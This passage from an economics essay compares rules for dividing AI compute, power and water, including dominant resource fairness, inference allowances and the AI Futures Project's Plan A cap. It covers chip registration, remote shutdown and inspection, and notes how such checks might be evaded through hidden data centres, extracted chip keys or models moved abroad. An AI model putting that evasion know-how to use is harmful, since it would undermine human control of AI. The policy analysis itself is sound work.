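In *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, Bonald and Roberts (2014) prefer another rule, proportional fairness. With two users, it maximises the product of their task counts. The table applies both rules to the first example, and then to the same example with B falsely claiming to need 2 GB per task instead of 1.

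| Rule | A, both honest | B, both honest | A, if B lies | B, if B lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal halves | 2.25 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| DRF | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Proportional fairness | 4.1 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

Proportional fairness gets more tasks done and uses the whole cluster, but B gains by lying. Bonald and Roberts argue that lying matters little when jobs arrive and finish at random, and that their rule then performs better. They may be right about a busy cluster with many small jobs, but a few large companies that share a supply for years would have much more opportunity to learn which lies benefit them.

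DRF also has weaknesses. If B opens a second account and the scheduler treats it as another user, B's two accounts together run 2.4 tasks and A runs only 1.8. The proof that users cannot gain by lying assumes that their needs stay the same. In a later version that evens out allocations over time as needs change, users can sometimes gain by misreporting in one round. None of these rules takes into account whether a task is worth running.

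### Water, power and chips together

DRF could also help divide the resources that data centres need. Suppose a region has 132 MW of power to spare on the hottest afternoon, 2.2 million gallons of water a day and 75,000 chips. Two companies want to fill halls that each hold 5,000 chips. One uses evaporative cooling and needs 10 MW and 0.2 million gallons of water a day per hall. The other uses dry cooling and needs 12 MW per hall but no water.

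If each company gets half of each resource, each can run 5.5 halls. Water is the first company's dominant resource and power is the second's, and each hall uses one-eleventh of the total supply of its company's dominant resource. Under DRF, each company can run six halls, and the twelve halls together use all the power. This leaves 15,000 chips without power and a million gallons of water a day unused.

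DRF treats each company's needs as fixed, but a data centre can often use more water to save power. If the second company used the spare water to cool five of its halls, it would save 10 MW, nearly enough to run another hall with dry cooling. A market in permits for both water and power could encourage that switch.

Dividing each site's resources separately can also be wasteful. Wang, who extended DRF to clusters with different kinds of servers, found that applying the rule to each server on its own is highly inefficient. Suppose one data-centre site has 12 units of power and 6 of water, and another has 6 of power and 12 of water. One company runs dry-cooled halls, which each need 2 units of power and 1 of water, and another runs evaporative halls, which each need 1 of power and 2 of water. If the companies share each site under DRF, each runs 4.5 halls in total. If each company instead gets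 the whole site that suits its halls, each runs 6.

No single authority controls water, power and chips, so nobody can apply DRF to all three. A utility could still reserve water or power on the condition that the company proves by set deadlines that it has secured the other things it needs, much as TSMC checks for finished buildings. The authorities would have to coordinate these conditions, or each might wait for another to approve the project first.

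## Proposals to cap total computing power

Computing power has no natural limit like the rainfall that limits how much water an aquifer can supply each year. The capacity of chip factories limits the total for now, but their owners are building more factories. A lasting limit would have to come from a law or a treaty, and somebody would have to choose the number. Two proposals from 2026 describe how such a limit might work. Nobody has tried either, so they can be judged only on whether their designs would work as intended.

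### Allowances for serving models

Bornstein and Bedi want to limit inference, the computing a company does to serve its models to users. They leave out training because they fear a limit on it would harm research. Each year a public body would give large AI companies free allowances, which they could use, sell or save. A company that did more inference than its allowances covered would pay a heavy penalty.

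Each allowance covers a set amount of power, such as one megawatt. By the paper's figures, OpenAI answered about 2.5 billion prompts a day in 2025, using up to 0.34 watt-hours for each. That is an average of up to about 35 MW, which about 35 one-megawatt allowances would have covered. Answers that involve long reasoning probably use more energy.

Grandfathering (A = γH, a fraction γ of past use H) would fix the total, because nothing a company does later can change its past use. Bornstein and Bedi prefer benchmarking, partly because they think grandfathering gives companies less reason to invest in efficient equipment. The formula for benchmarking is

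A = O × B × C

O is the company's output, which for AI means the number of operations it performs, and B is the power allowed per operation. C is an adjustment that the authority sets for each company, for example above 1 to reward clean energy or below 1 as a penalty. A company that needs E of power per operation can therefore perform

F = A/E = O × C × B/E

When C is 1, a company that exactly meets the benchmark may perform as many operations as it already does (F equals O), and one that needs a fifth less power than the benchmark may perform 25 per cent more. Those extra operations then count as output when the authority next sets the company's allowance.

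Like any benchmark per unit of output, this one does not fix the total. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, and total operations to fall with it. But if the benchmark and every company's power per operation both fall by 10 per cent, the ratio between them (B/E) stays the same, so companies are allowed as many operations as before. If operations meanwhile grow by half, power use rises by 35 per cent.

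### What the proof shows

Bornstein and Bedi also prove that companies in their scheme would perform fewer operations. In their model, a company that performs x operations has a loss (a measure of its model's errors) of 1/x^k, where k is a positive number. Each operation costs a. The company does best with

x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1))

Now suppose that it can buy or sell allowances at a price of b per operation. Each operation then costs a + b, because the company could have sold the allowance instead:

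x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1))

This is smaller whenever b is above zero. If k is 1 and a and b are both 0.01, operations fall from 10 to about 7.1.

The second formula does not contain the number of allowances, because the model assumes a price instead of working it out from supply and demand. The company therefore performs 7.1 operations whether it receives allowances for 5 or for 50. If all companies were like this one and each received allowances for 10 operations, they would all want to sell at the assumed price, so the price would drop to zero and they would go on performing 10. If each received allowances for 5, the price would rise to 0.03. The proof shows that a positive price reduces computing, as a tax would, but not that the scheme would produce a positive price.

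Benchmarking also weakens the effect of any price, because each operation earns allowances for later years. Bornstein and Bedi mention the European Union's practice of averaging output over two years. Under that rule, a company that meets the benchmark uses one allowance for an extra operation and gets half of one back in each of the next two years. If the allowance price does not change and interest is 10 per cent, the two halves are worth 87 per cent of the allowance used. The net cost of the operation is therefore only 13 per cent of the allowance price, and in the example operations fall by 6 per cent instead of 29 per cent.

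The authority could fix the total first and then divide it in proportion to each company's benchmark allowance. This would cap the total, but a company could still take allowances from its rivals by running more operations. Auctioning the allowances would remove that incentive to run more.

Leaving out training creates another gap. A company can train a small model for longer so that it matches a larger model's answers while using fewer operations for each one. The scheme would reward this as efficiency even if the extra training used more computing than the company saved. The same chips can train models and generate answers, so inspectors would also have to know which task the chips were doing.

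### A cap meant to buy time

The other proposal is about AI safety, not saving power. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, is a detailed story about a policy it calls Plan A. The group expects superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way, to arrive in 2030 if governments do not act. In the story, the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040 so that researchers have time to make it safe. The group presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction.

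The harm that Plan A addresses is more like pollution than overfishing. A company that races ahead adds to a danger that everyone faces, according to Plan A, but it does not use up its rivals' chips.

In the scenario, countries confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and let production of chips and robots grow no more than fourfold each year. The American cap in 2032 is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents. Forecasters use the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, as a unit of computing power. Governments auction permits, which companies can trade, and share the proceeds among all citizens. A robot permit costs about $200,000, and the dividend that year is $45,000. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gives the limit as one doubling a year, though that figure may refer to the whole economy rather than to chips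 and robots.

These caps are very high by today's standards. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published earlier by the same group, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027, after growth of 2.25 times a year. A fourfold limit would not restrict an industry growing at that pace. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that a shortage of precision gears limits output of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, which is 30 times current output. Plan A's caps would matter only if AI and robots allowed factories to be built much faster than they are now.

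The proposed caps would also do little for power grids. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 5 billion of them would need 3,500 GW, about 21 times PJM's expected peak demand. Even if the chips of 2032 needed only a tenth as much power for the same work, the total would still be about twice PJM's peak.

If companies bought all 80 million robot permits in 2032, they would pay $16 trillion, slightly more than enough to give each of about 340 million Americans a $45,000 dividend. The American economy currently produces roughly $30 trillion a year. If the predicted boom did not happen, companies would need fewer permits than the cap allowed, and both the permit price and the dividend would collapse.

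### Dividing the cap between countries

There is no obvious rule for dividing a world cap among countries. The United States hosts about three-quarters of high-performance AI computing, so it would gain from a division based on present use. China has about four times as many people and would do better with equal shares per head. For robots, the United States would probably object to a division based on present use, because China is ahead. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. If governments expected a division based on present use, each would have a reason to build as much as possible before the deal, like the fishing firms that expected grandfathering.

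In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi reports the objection that China would never accept permanent second place while America would insist on staying ahead. If so, there may be no terms that both would sign. Zvi does not endorse the plan as written, but replies that many treaties looked impossible until governments signed them, and that both countries would have a lot to gain.

A critical essay that shares the scenario's main title, *AI 2040*, objects that the deal has no procedure for making decisions. If the two governments disagreed about next year's cap, the one with more bargaining power would probably prevail. Pumpers in California could take such disputes to court, but no court can bind the United States and China in the same way.

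Plan A relies instead on the threat that each country could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. This threat is also meant to answer Tom Davidson, one of the critics Zvi cites, who worries that years of permitted growth would leave both sides with far more chips for a race if the agreement collapsed. The threat helps only if each government believes that the other would carry it out and that it would work.

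A lower cap would reduce this danger. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who worked on the scenario suggests restricting the supply of chips much more heavily, while accepting that algorithms would keep improving. They think this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years. It would also sacrifice much of the economic growth that pays for the dividend, which could make the deal harder to keep.

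### Counting the chips

The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers are doing, because they cannot work without it. Inspectors have to confirm that known data centres are used as their owners declare and that nobody is hiding others. Secret data centres may be hard to find, since developers can link several small sites to work as one. Tracking chips from the factory looks more practical.

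Plan A would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and software in the chips would eventually let either China or the United States shut them down. The post answers critics who fear the plan would create a surveillance state. One such critic, Ramez Naam, whom Zvi quotes, argues that it violates at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections of speech and against searches. The post compares the rules to those for addictive medicines, which cause doctors and patients a lot of trouble, including occasional shortages, but have not turned the country into a surveillance state. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, also worked on the scenario, so he has a stake in the argument.

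Counting new advanced chips should be far easier than finding thousands of unlicensed wells in La Mancha, because so few companies make the chips. Small errors would still matter, because if the world has 100 million H100-equivalents when counting begins and inspectors miss 1 per cent, someone could have a million of them. Chips could prove where they are by signing messages with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects. IFP, an American think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre, which suggests that the technology still needs a full-scale test.

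Ordinary phones and computers are a smaller problem for now. Plan A estimates that training one leading model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers linked together, which nobody could arrange in secret. The largest successful training run spread across many locations reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a leading model, and it used AI chips. If production of consumer devices were heading for twice its present level, the plan would cap these devices too, or have manufacturers redesign them so they could not train AI. Astral Codex Ten expects production to double by the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

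A cap on chips is harder to escape by moving abroad than a cap on operations. If the few chip manufacturers sell only to registered buyers, a company that moves to a country outside the agreement cannot get new chips there. Under Bornstein and Bedi's scheme, which caps operations, a company could move its chips abroad or rent some there and still serve the same customers. They call this "AI leakage" and hope that free allowances will prevent it.

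### Who would gain and what it would cost

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that Plan A would create "state-administered scarcity rents". *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the plan would greatly reduce AI companies' profits. Any cap that restricts production creates rents, but an auction gives much of that money to the public. The objection applies more to Bornstein and Bedi's scheme. If all companies are equally efficient and C is 1 for each, a company that performs half of all operations receives half of the free allowances. A small company would gain from the scheme only if it were more efficient than the benchmark.

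An auction can still favour the richest companies. Plan A tries to offset this by making companies publish their research and giving smaller countries a share of the computing power. It predicts that by 2035 about ten AI companies will have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader, which could still hold about 30 per cent of the total. Astral Codex Ten warns that a less idealistic government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power, such as a ban on releasing new models for anyone to download, and drop the publication rule.

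A cap could also needlessly delay medicines, products and higher incomes. Zvi accepts that anyone who does not expect superintelligence soon should oppose Plan A, so much of the dispute is about forecasts. Maxwell Tabarrok, a critic, asks what a pause in 2023 could have taught anyone about making today's models safe. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, replies that the plan lets AI advance quickly until it matches the best human experts, and only then pauses it.

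Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is unsure who is right. He suggests agreeing now on events that would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. People who expect no such event would lose nothing by agreeing. Drought rules for the Edwards Aquifer work similarly, with cuts that begin when the water falls to a set level. But Texas already had an authority that could enforce those cuts, and Zvi doubts that anyone would honour Buterin's bargain if one of the agreed events occurred.

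### Permits as a tax on capital

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) analyses who would receive the income, and treats Plan A's permits as equivalent to a tax on chips and robots combined with an equal payment to every citizen. A company that has to buy a permit for each robot faces the same extra cost as it would under a tax on robots.

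In their model, once AI can do all essential work, chips and robots become the scarce input and nearly all income goes to their owners. If the government taxes this income at a rate τ and shares out the proceeds equally, the variance of people's incomes is proportional to

(1 − τ)²

A tax of 50 per cent therefore cuts the variance to a quarter. It spreads income more widely but leaves ownership just as concentrated. A tax on the tokens that AI companies sell would do less in the long run because AI software would earn a shrinking share of all income.

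Permits have one practical advantage over an ordinary capital tax. Companies must pay before they build, which makes payment harder to avoid, especially if inspectors watch the zones closely. But permits and a tax are equivalent only in their financial effects. Growiec and colleagues assume throughout that people keep control of AI, whereas Plan A is motivated by doubt that they will. A cap would limit the number of chips no matter how much companies were willing to pay, which a tax would not do.

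### Taxing electricity instead

A tax on data centres' electricity would be much easier to introduce than either cap. Growiec and colleagues point out that electricity meters already exist, and that the tax would encourage companies to save energy. But it would be a poor way to limit computing, because if new chips perform twice as many operations per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each operation halves. Bornstein and Bedi add that a flat tax would charge the same rate for solar power as for coal power.

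The tax they discuss, 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, would cost a 1,000 MW campus about $456 million a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of a new data centre's earnings works out at about $2.70 per kilowatt-hour at full capacity. The tax would take 2 per cent of that, so it would probably change little except perhaps where companies build.

Timing matters more than the total amount. A flat tax is the same at three in the morning as on the hottest afternoon, although the grid is short of power for only a small part of the year. Suppose the government taxed only the 100 hours when power is scarcest, at a rate that would raise the same $456 million from a campus running at full power. The rate would be $4.56 per kilowatt-hour, more than the campus earns from using that power. The company would do better to switch off during those hours, which would free 1,000 MW for other customers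 when they needed it most.

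## Where the comparison fails for information goods

Water, power and chips are rival, but the information that AI developers produce with them is not. Paul Romer gave the standard economic account of this in 1990. A design costs something to create, but any number of factories can then use it at once, so a manufacturer who wants to double output needs twice the factories, workers and materials but only one design. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti extended the argument to data in 2020. Records of one car's journeys can help train the software of every other car without being used up.

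A model's weights are a file and an algorithm is an idea, so everyone can use both at once. But running a model uses chip time, electricity and cooling water that are then unavailable to anyone else. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that an exchange of 750 tokens with a model of half a trillion weights takes about 8 × 10^14 operations, which would occupy a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second for at least 0.8 seconds.

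Non-rival information can still be excludable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Such knowledge is a club good until somebody publishes it, when it becomes a public good.

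### Five models or one

One model can serve everybody, so competing developers duplicate much of their training. If five developers each use 100 units of computing for training and 20 for serving users, they use 600 in total. One shared model would need only 200 to serve the same users, with 100 for training and 100 for serving. Fishing has no equivalent, since five boats can't all sell the same fish. The shared model would leave more power and cooling water for others.

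The saving depends on how much of the computing goes into training.

| Training, each | Serving, each | Five models | One shared model | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 600 | 200 | 67% |
| 60 | 60 | 600 | 360 | 40% |
| 20 | 100 | 600 | 520 | 13% |

By Bornstein and Bedi's figures, training a leading model takes nearly 10^27 operations, and OpenAI uses about as many in a year to answer prompts. A developer that trains one such model a year is therefore probably closest to the middle row. Experiments and abandoned training runs would move it towards the first row.

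Competition between AI developers may be worth the duplication. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. Quality-adjusted prices there fall by about 70 per cent a year, because new models arrive rather than because companies cut the prices of old ones. A sole developer would have less reason to release something better. Suppose training a model as good as today's costs 100 units, and competition cuts that cost by 90 per cent each year, while a sole developer only halves it. After one year, five competitors could each train such a model for 10 units, or 50 in total, and the sole developer would also need 50. After two years, the competitors would need 5 in total and the sole developer 25. However, nobody knows how much of the real progress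 comes from competition.

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can compete to serve it without repeating the training. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 20 companies serve some of the open models on OpenRouter. Open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones that do equally well on benchmarks. Yet they account for less than 30 per cent of the tokens customers use, so many buyers seem to value something the benchmarks don't measure.

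Low prices also make it harder to pay for training. If five companies host the same free model and compete until prices fall to the cost of serving it, nobody recovers the 100 units spent on training. Romer's argument implies that a company will pay for a new design only if it can later charge more for the design than it costs to use. A government could fund the training instead, or a company could release a model to attract customers for something else.

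One shared model would also concentrate power in whoever controlled it, and any fault in it would affect all its users. Copies of the same model tend to act alike, as in the experiment where 16 agents all rushed to use the same server.

### When the same compute produces more

A cap on computing power limits only an input, unlike a cap on pumping, which limits the activity that does the damage. Developers can do more with the same computing power as algorithms and data improve. Fishery managers who limit the number of boats have a similar problem when the boats get better engines and nets.

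Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year, but the rate is hard to measure, and the 80 per cent range runs from twofold to fiftyfold. If the best guess is right, an authority that wanted to hold capability steady would have to cut the cap on training compute by 90 per cent every year. At the ends of the range, the yearly cut would be 50 or 98 per cent.

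Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this directly by training small models with the public methods and data of different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient in six years, slightly less than doubling each year. This is well below Epoch AI's best guess, but the largest test used only 10^19 operations, about a hundred-millionth of what it takes to train a leading model. The tests also covered only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

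Much of the recent progress came later in training, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives another example, GPT-5, which took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a cap on training compute at GPT-4.5's level would not have prevented it.

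A shortage of chips may even encourage efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls gave Chinese developers a strong reason to get more out of limited hardware. They credit the Chinese company DeepSeek with matching leading models at a fraction of the cost.

There is also evidence that a cap on compute would slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In Epoch AI's account of the results, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, developers limited to small training runs would miss most of it, and might not discover such improvements at all. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, and the estimates for large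 models extrapolate far beyond that.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) contrasts two models that show what is at stake. The usual one is

C = A × T

where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T capped, algorithms that are ten times better still raise capability tenfold. In the extreme alternative, better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough compute to exploit them, so a cap on T eventually stops progress. The truth is probably somewhere in between, which means that a cap on compute would slow AI down without holding it at a chosen level.

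### The 2026 jump in pretraining

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, here OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times faster. Loss can be converted into the number of equally likely options a model is in effect choosing between for each token. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, that number fell by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 14 per cent a year after.

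These figures combine more compute, better data and better algorithms, so they do not show how much of the improvement a cap on compute would have prevented. The pseudonymous writer gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) thinks that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research and much more compute at once. If so, a cap would have prevented part of the improvement, and the recent pace may not last.

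The measurement may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test set is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the result is an artefact, although Mowshowitz doubts this. The loss also barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, even though the models became far more capable.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that loss figures show competitors where OpenAI stands, but he considers shared safety standards more urgent. He proposes that each company promise not to go below a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit would track capability more closely than a limit on the number of chips.

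In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that a limit would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, or to use the delay to find better training methods. A data centre makes a similar substitution when it uses more electricity because water is short.

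A cap on water or power is still just as effective. If a town limits a data centre to a million gallons a day, better algorithms let the company get more AI from that water, but the town loses no more than the limit.

### Whether efficiency reduces total use

If AI needs less power for each answer, people may ask for so many more answers that total power use rises, like the rebound that followed efficient irrigation in Kansas. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) points out that this requires elastic demand as well as better efficiency. Let e be the elasticity, the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 per cent. If efficiency doubles and the price halves, total resource use is multiplied by

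2^(e − 1)

Use falls by 29 per cent if e is 0.5, stays the same if e is 1, and rises by 15 per cent if e is 1.2. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites estimates of both 0.5 and 1.2 for cloud computing, but found none for matrix multiplication, the arithmetic that makes up most AI computing.

Demirer and colleagues estimate a price elasticity of demand just above 1 when one host changes its price for a model that others also serve. When a host cuts its price, some of its extra demand must come from those other hosts, so total demand should respond less. Demirer and colleagues conclude that lower prices are unlikely to raise total use in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), another study of OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds little to price, although some very cheap models attracted many new uses.

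Total use has risen over several years despite large gains in efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi report that Google cut its emissions per prompt more than thirtyfold while emissions from AI kept growing. Meta's electricity demand for AI also rose, and *Expert Assessment* (2025) attributes this to new uses that efficiency made possible. But these examples do not show how much demand would have grown without the efficiency gains.

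Falling prices seem to explain only a small part of OpenRouter's growth. By Zhang and colleagues' figures, the platform handled 12 billion tokens a week in February 2024 and 164 trillion by October 2026, an increase of nearly 14,000 times. A price fall of 70 per cent a year makes tokens about 25 times cheaper over that period. With a price elasticity of 1, that alone would have increased use about 25-fold. Most of the rest presumably came from better models, new kinds of software and the platform's own popularity.

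Efficiency restrained energy use in the past. Between 2015 and 2022, the work done by the world's data centres grew by 340 per cent, but their energy use rose by only 20 to 70 per cent, according to figures in *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026). The energy used per unit of work therefore fell by 61 to 73 per cent. AI may differ because buyers can spend the savings on better answers. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of matching 2023's best models had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price paid per token stayed roughly constant because customers kept moving to better models.

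Efficiency alone is therefore unlikely to keep AI within a fixed supply of water or power. Efficiency is more useful under a cap, because the savings can then only go into more computing within the same limit.

### Models that leave the capped area

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A company can copy it to another continent in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If a dry region caps cooling water, the company can therefore serve the region's users from elsewhere, which is a good result unless the new location is also short of water and has no cap.

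Copying is a bigger problem for limits on what AI can do. A country that restricts training at home can still receive models trained elsewhere, and nobody can recall weights after publication. The number of companies serving models on OpenRouter also grew from 27 to 90 during 2025, mostly because companies joined to run open models.

A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without its weights by training a smaller model on its answers. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's capabilities using 3 per cent of the training compute. Anyone who runs a copy still needs chips, so a limit on chips, as in Plan A, is harder to evade by copying than a limit on training.

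### Racing for the lead

Companies may invest too much in AI even if they pay the full price of everything they use. In a standard model of contests, from the economist Gordon Tullock, firms compete for a fixed prize, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. With n firms and a prize of V, total spending is

V(n − 1)/n

Two firms competing for a prize of 1,000 spend 250 each, while five spend 160 each, or 800 in total. If all five halved their spending, each would have the same chance of winning and they would save 400 between them. As in the fishery, each firm ignores how its own effort lowers the return on everyone else's. Property rights in water, power and chips do not solve this problem, because the firms are competing for the lead.

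A lead in AI is short-lived. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within 12 weeks and falls by 96 per cent in a year. Rivals' newer models take about four-fifths of the lost share. However, the market grew so fast that the typical leading model still on sale after a year earned only 8 per cent less than before.

Yet Zhang and colleagues conclude that companies invest too little. Unlike Tullock's prize, the value of AI grows when companies spend more on it. A new model benefits customers beyond what they pay for it, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that the business it takes from rivals is worth three-quarters of that extra benefit. If the extra benefit is 100, rivals lose 75, so customers and rivals together gain 25 that the developer doesn't count when deciding how much to invest.

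This result depends on particular assumptions about demand, and it covers only AI companies and their customers. If the new AI model also caused harm worth 40 to other people, for example by adding to safety risks or to a water shortage that prices do not reflect, its effect on everyone except the developer would change from a gain of 25 to a loss of 15. The developer would then be investing too much. Whether the race is wasteful therefore depends largely on harms that market data do not measure.

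### Knowledge as a commons

Charlotte Hess and Elinor Ostrom argued in 2007 that people can manage knowledge as a commons even though it is non-rival, because storing, organising and distributing it takes labour and equipment that are rival. Garrido-Merchán applies this to AI. Copying a dataset leaves it intact, but somebody has to host it, correct it and keep track of where it came from. A benchmark also loses its value if nobody keeps its questions out of models' training data.

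AI crawlers, programs that download web pages for AI companies, are a good test of this view. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that downloads of images and videos were using 50 per cent more bandwidth than in January 2024, largely because of automated programs, or bots. Bots accounted for about 35 per cent of page views but 65 per cent of the traffic that was most expensive to serve. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, while bots also request obscure pages that must come from its main data centres.

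Smaller sites are less able to handle the load. Read the Docs, which hosts software documentation, reported that one crawler downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024 and cost it more than $5,000 in bandwidth. When the site blocked AI crawlers, its traffic fell by 75 per cent.

Hess and Ostrom are right about hosting. A busy server is rival, and anyone can visit an open website. The owner of a crawler bears almost none of the damage it causes, whereas Hardin's herder bears a tenth of the damage he causes. Site owners can set quotas on how many pages each visitor may request per minute, or charge fees. Many also publish a file to ask crawlers to stay away, but crawlers can ignore it.

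The pages themselves remain non-rival, so companies can reduce the load on a site by sharing copies, a remedy that fisheries do not have. If 20 companies each download the same terabyte, the site sends 20 terabytes, but it sends only one if a single company downloads the data and passes copies to the others. Wikimedia already offers complete copies of its text for download, though these do not help a company that needs the current version of a page.

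Garrido-Merchán goes further and treats all the layers of AI, including weights, as commons. The comparison is weaker for published models, because another user adds almost nothing to the cost of maintaining a model and many companies can host copies. The difficulty is getting someone to pay for the upkeep. This is the usual problem with a public good, and a cap on use would not solve it.

### When too many owners can say no

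Information can also be underused. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described shops in Moscow that stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several bodies each had the right to block the use of a shop, and getting them all to agree was too difficult. Heller called this an anticommons. The same year, he and Rebecca Eisenberg warned that patents on gene fragments could hold back medical research in the same way.

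James Buchanan and Yong Yoon showed in 2000 that the anticommons mirrors the commons. Suppose that a developer needs permission from every owner of a dataset, and that demand for the data is 120 minus the total fee. A single owner would charge 60, and developers would use 60 units, earning the owner 3,600. If five owners set their fees separately, each charges 20, the total fee is 100 and use falls to 20. Together they earn 2,000, the same amount that five users earned from the shared resource in the earlier model. Each owner charges too much because it ignores the other owners' losses, just as each user in that model took too much because it ignored the other users' losses.

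In practice, people often find ways around such rights. When John Walsh, Ashish Arora and Wesley Cohen interviewed biomedical researchers and companies for a 2003 study, they found that patents had stopped few projects. Researchers bought licences, changed their methods or ignored the patents.

AI developers may find it harder to work around restrictions on data, because a training set can include material from millions of owners. Garrido-Merchán notes that the supply of good, openly licensed data is shrinking as owners restrict its use for AI. Shayne Longpre and colleagues found in 2024 that new restrictions had, in a single year, closed off more than a quarter of the most important sources in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. A university probably can't negotiate hundreds of licences the way a large company can.

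If one body licensed all five owners' data for a single fee, use would triple and the owners would earn more. Making the data free would increase use to 120, but the owners would earn nothing and might produce less data. Even a single owner may share too little. Jones and Tonetti point out that companies may hoard data for fear that a competitor would use it to replace them.

Overuse of a website's server can also lead to underuse of its contents. A site that blocks all AI crawlers to keep its bandwidth bill down also shuts out careful ones, including those run by university researchers. Offering one downloadable copy would reduce the load on the server and keep the information available.
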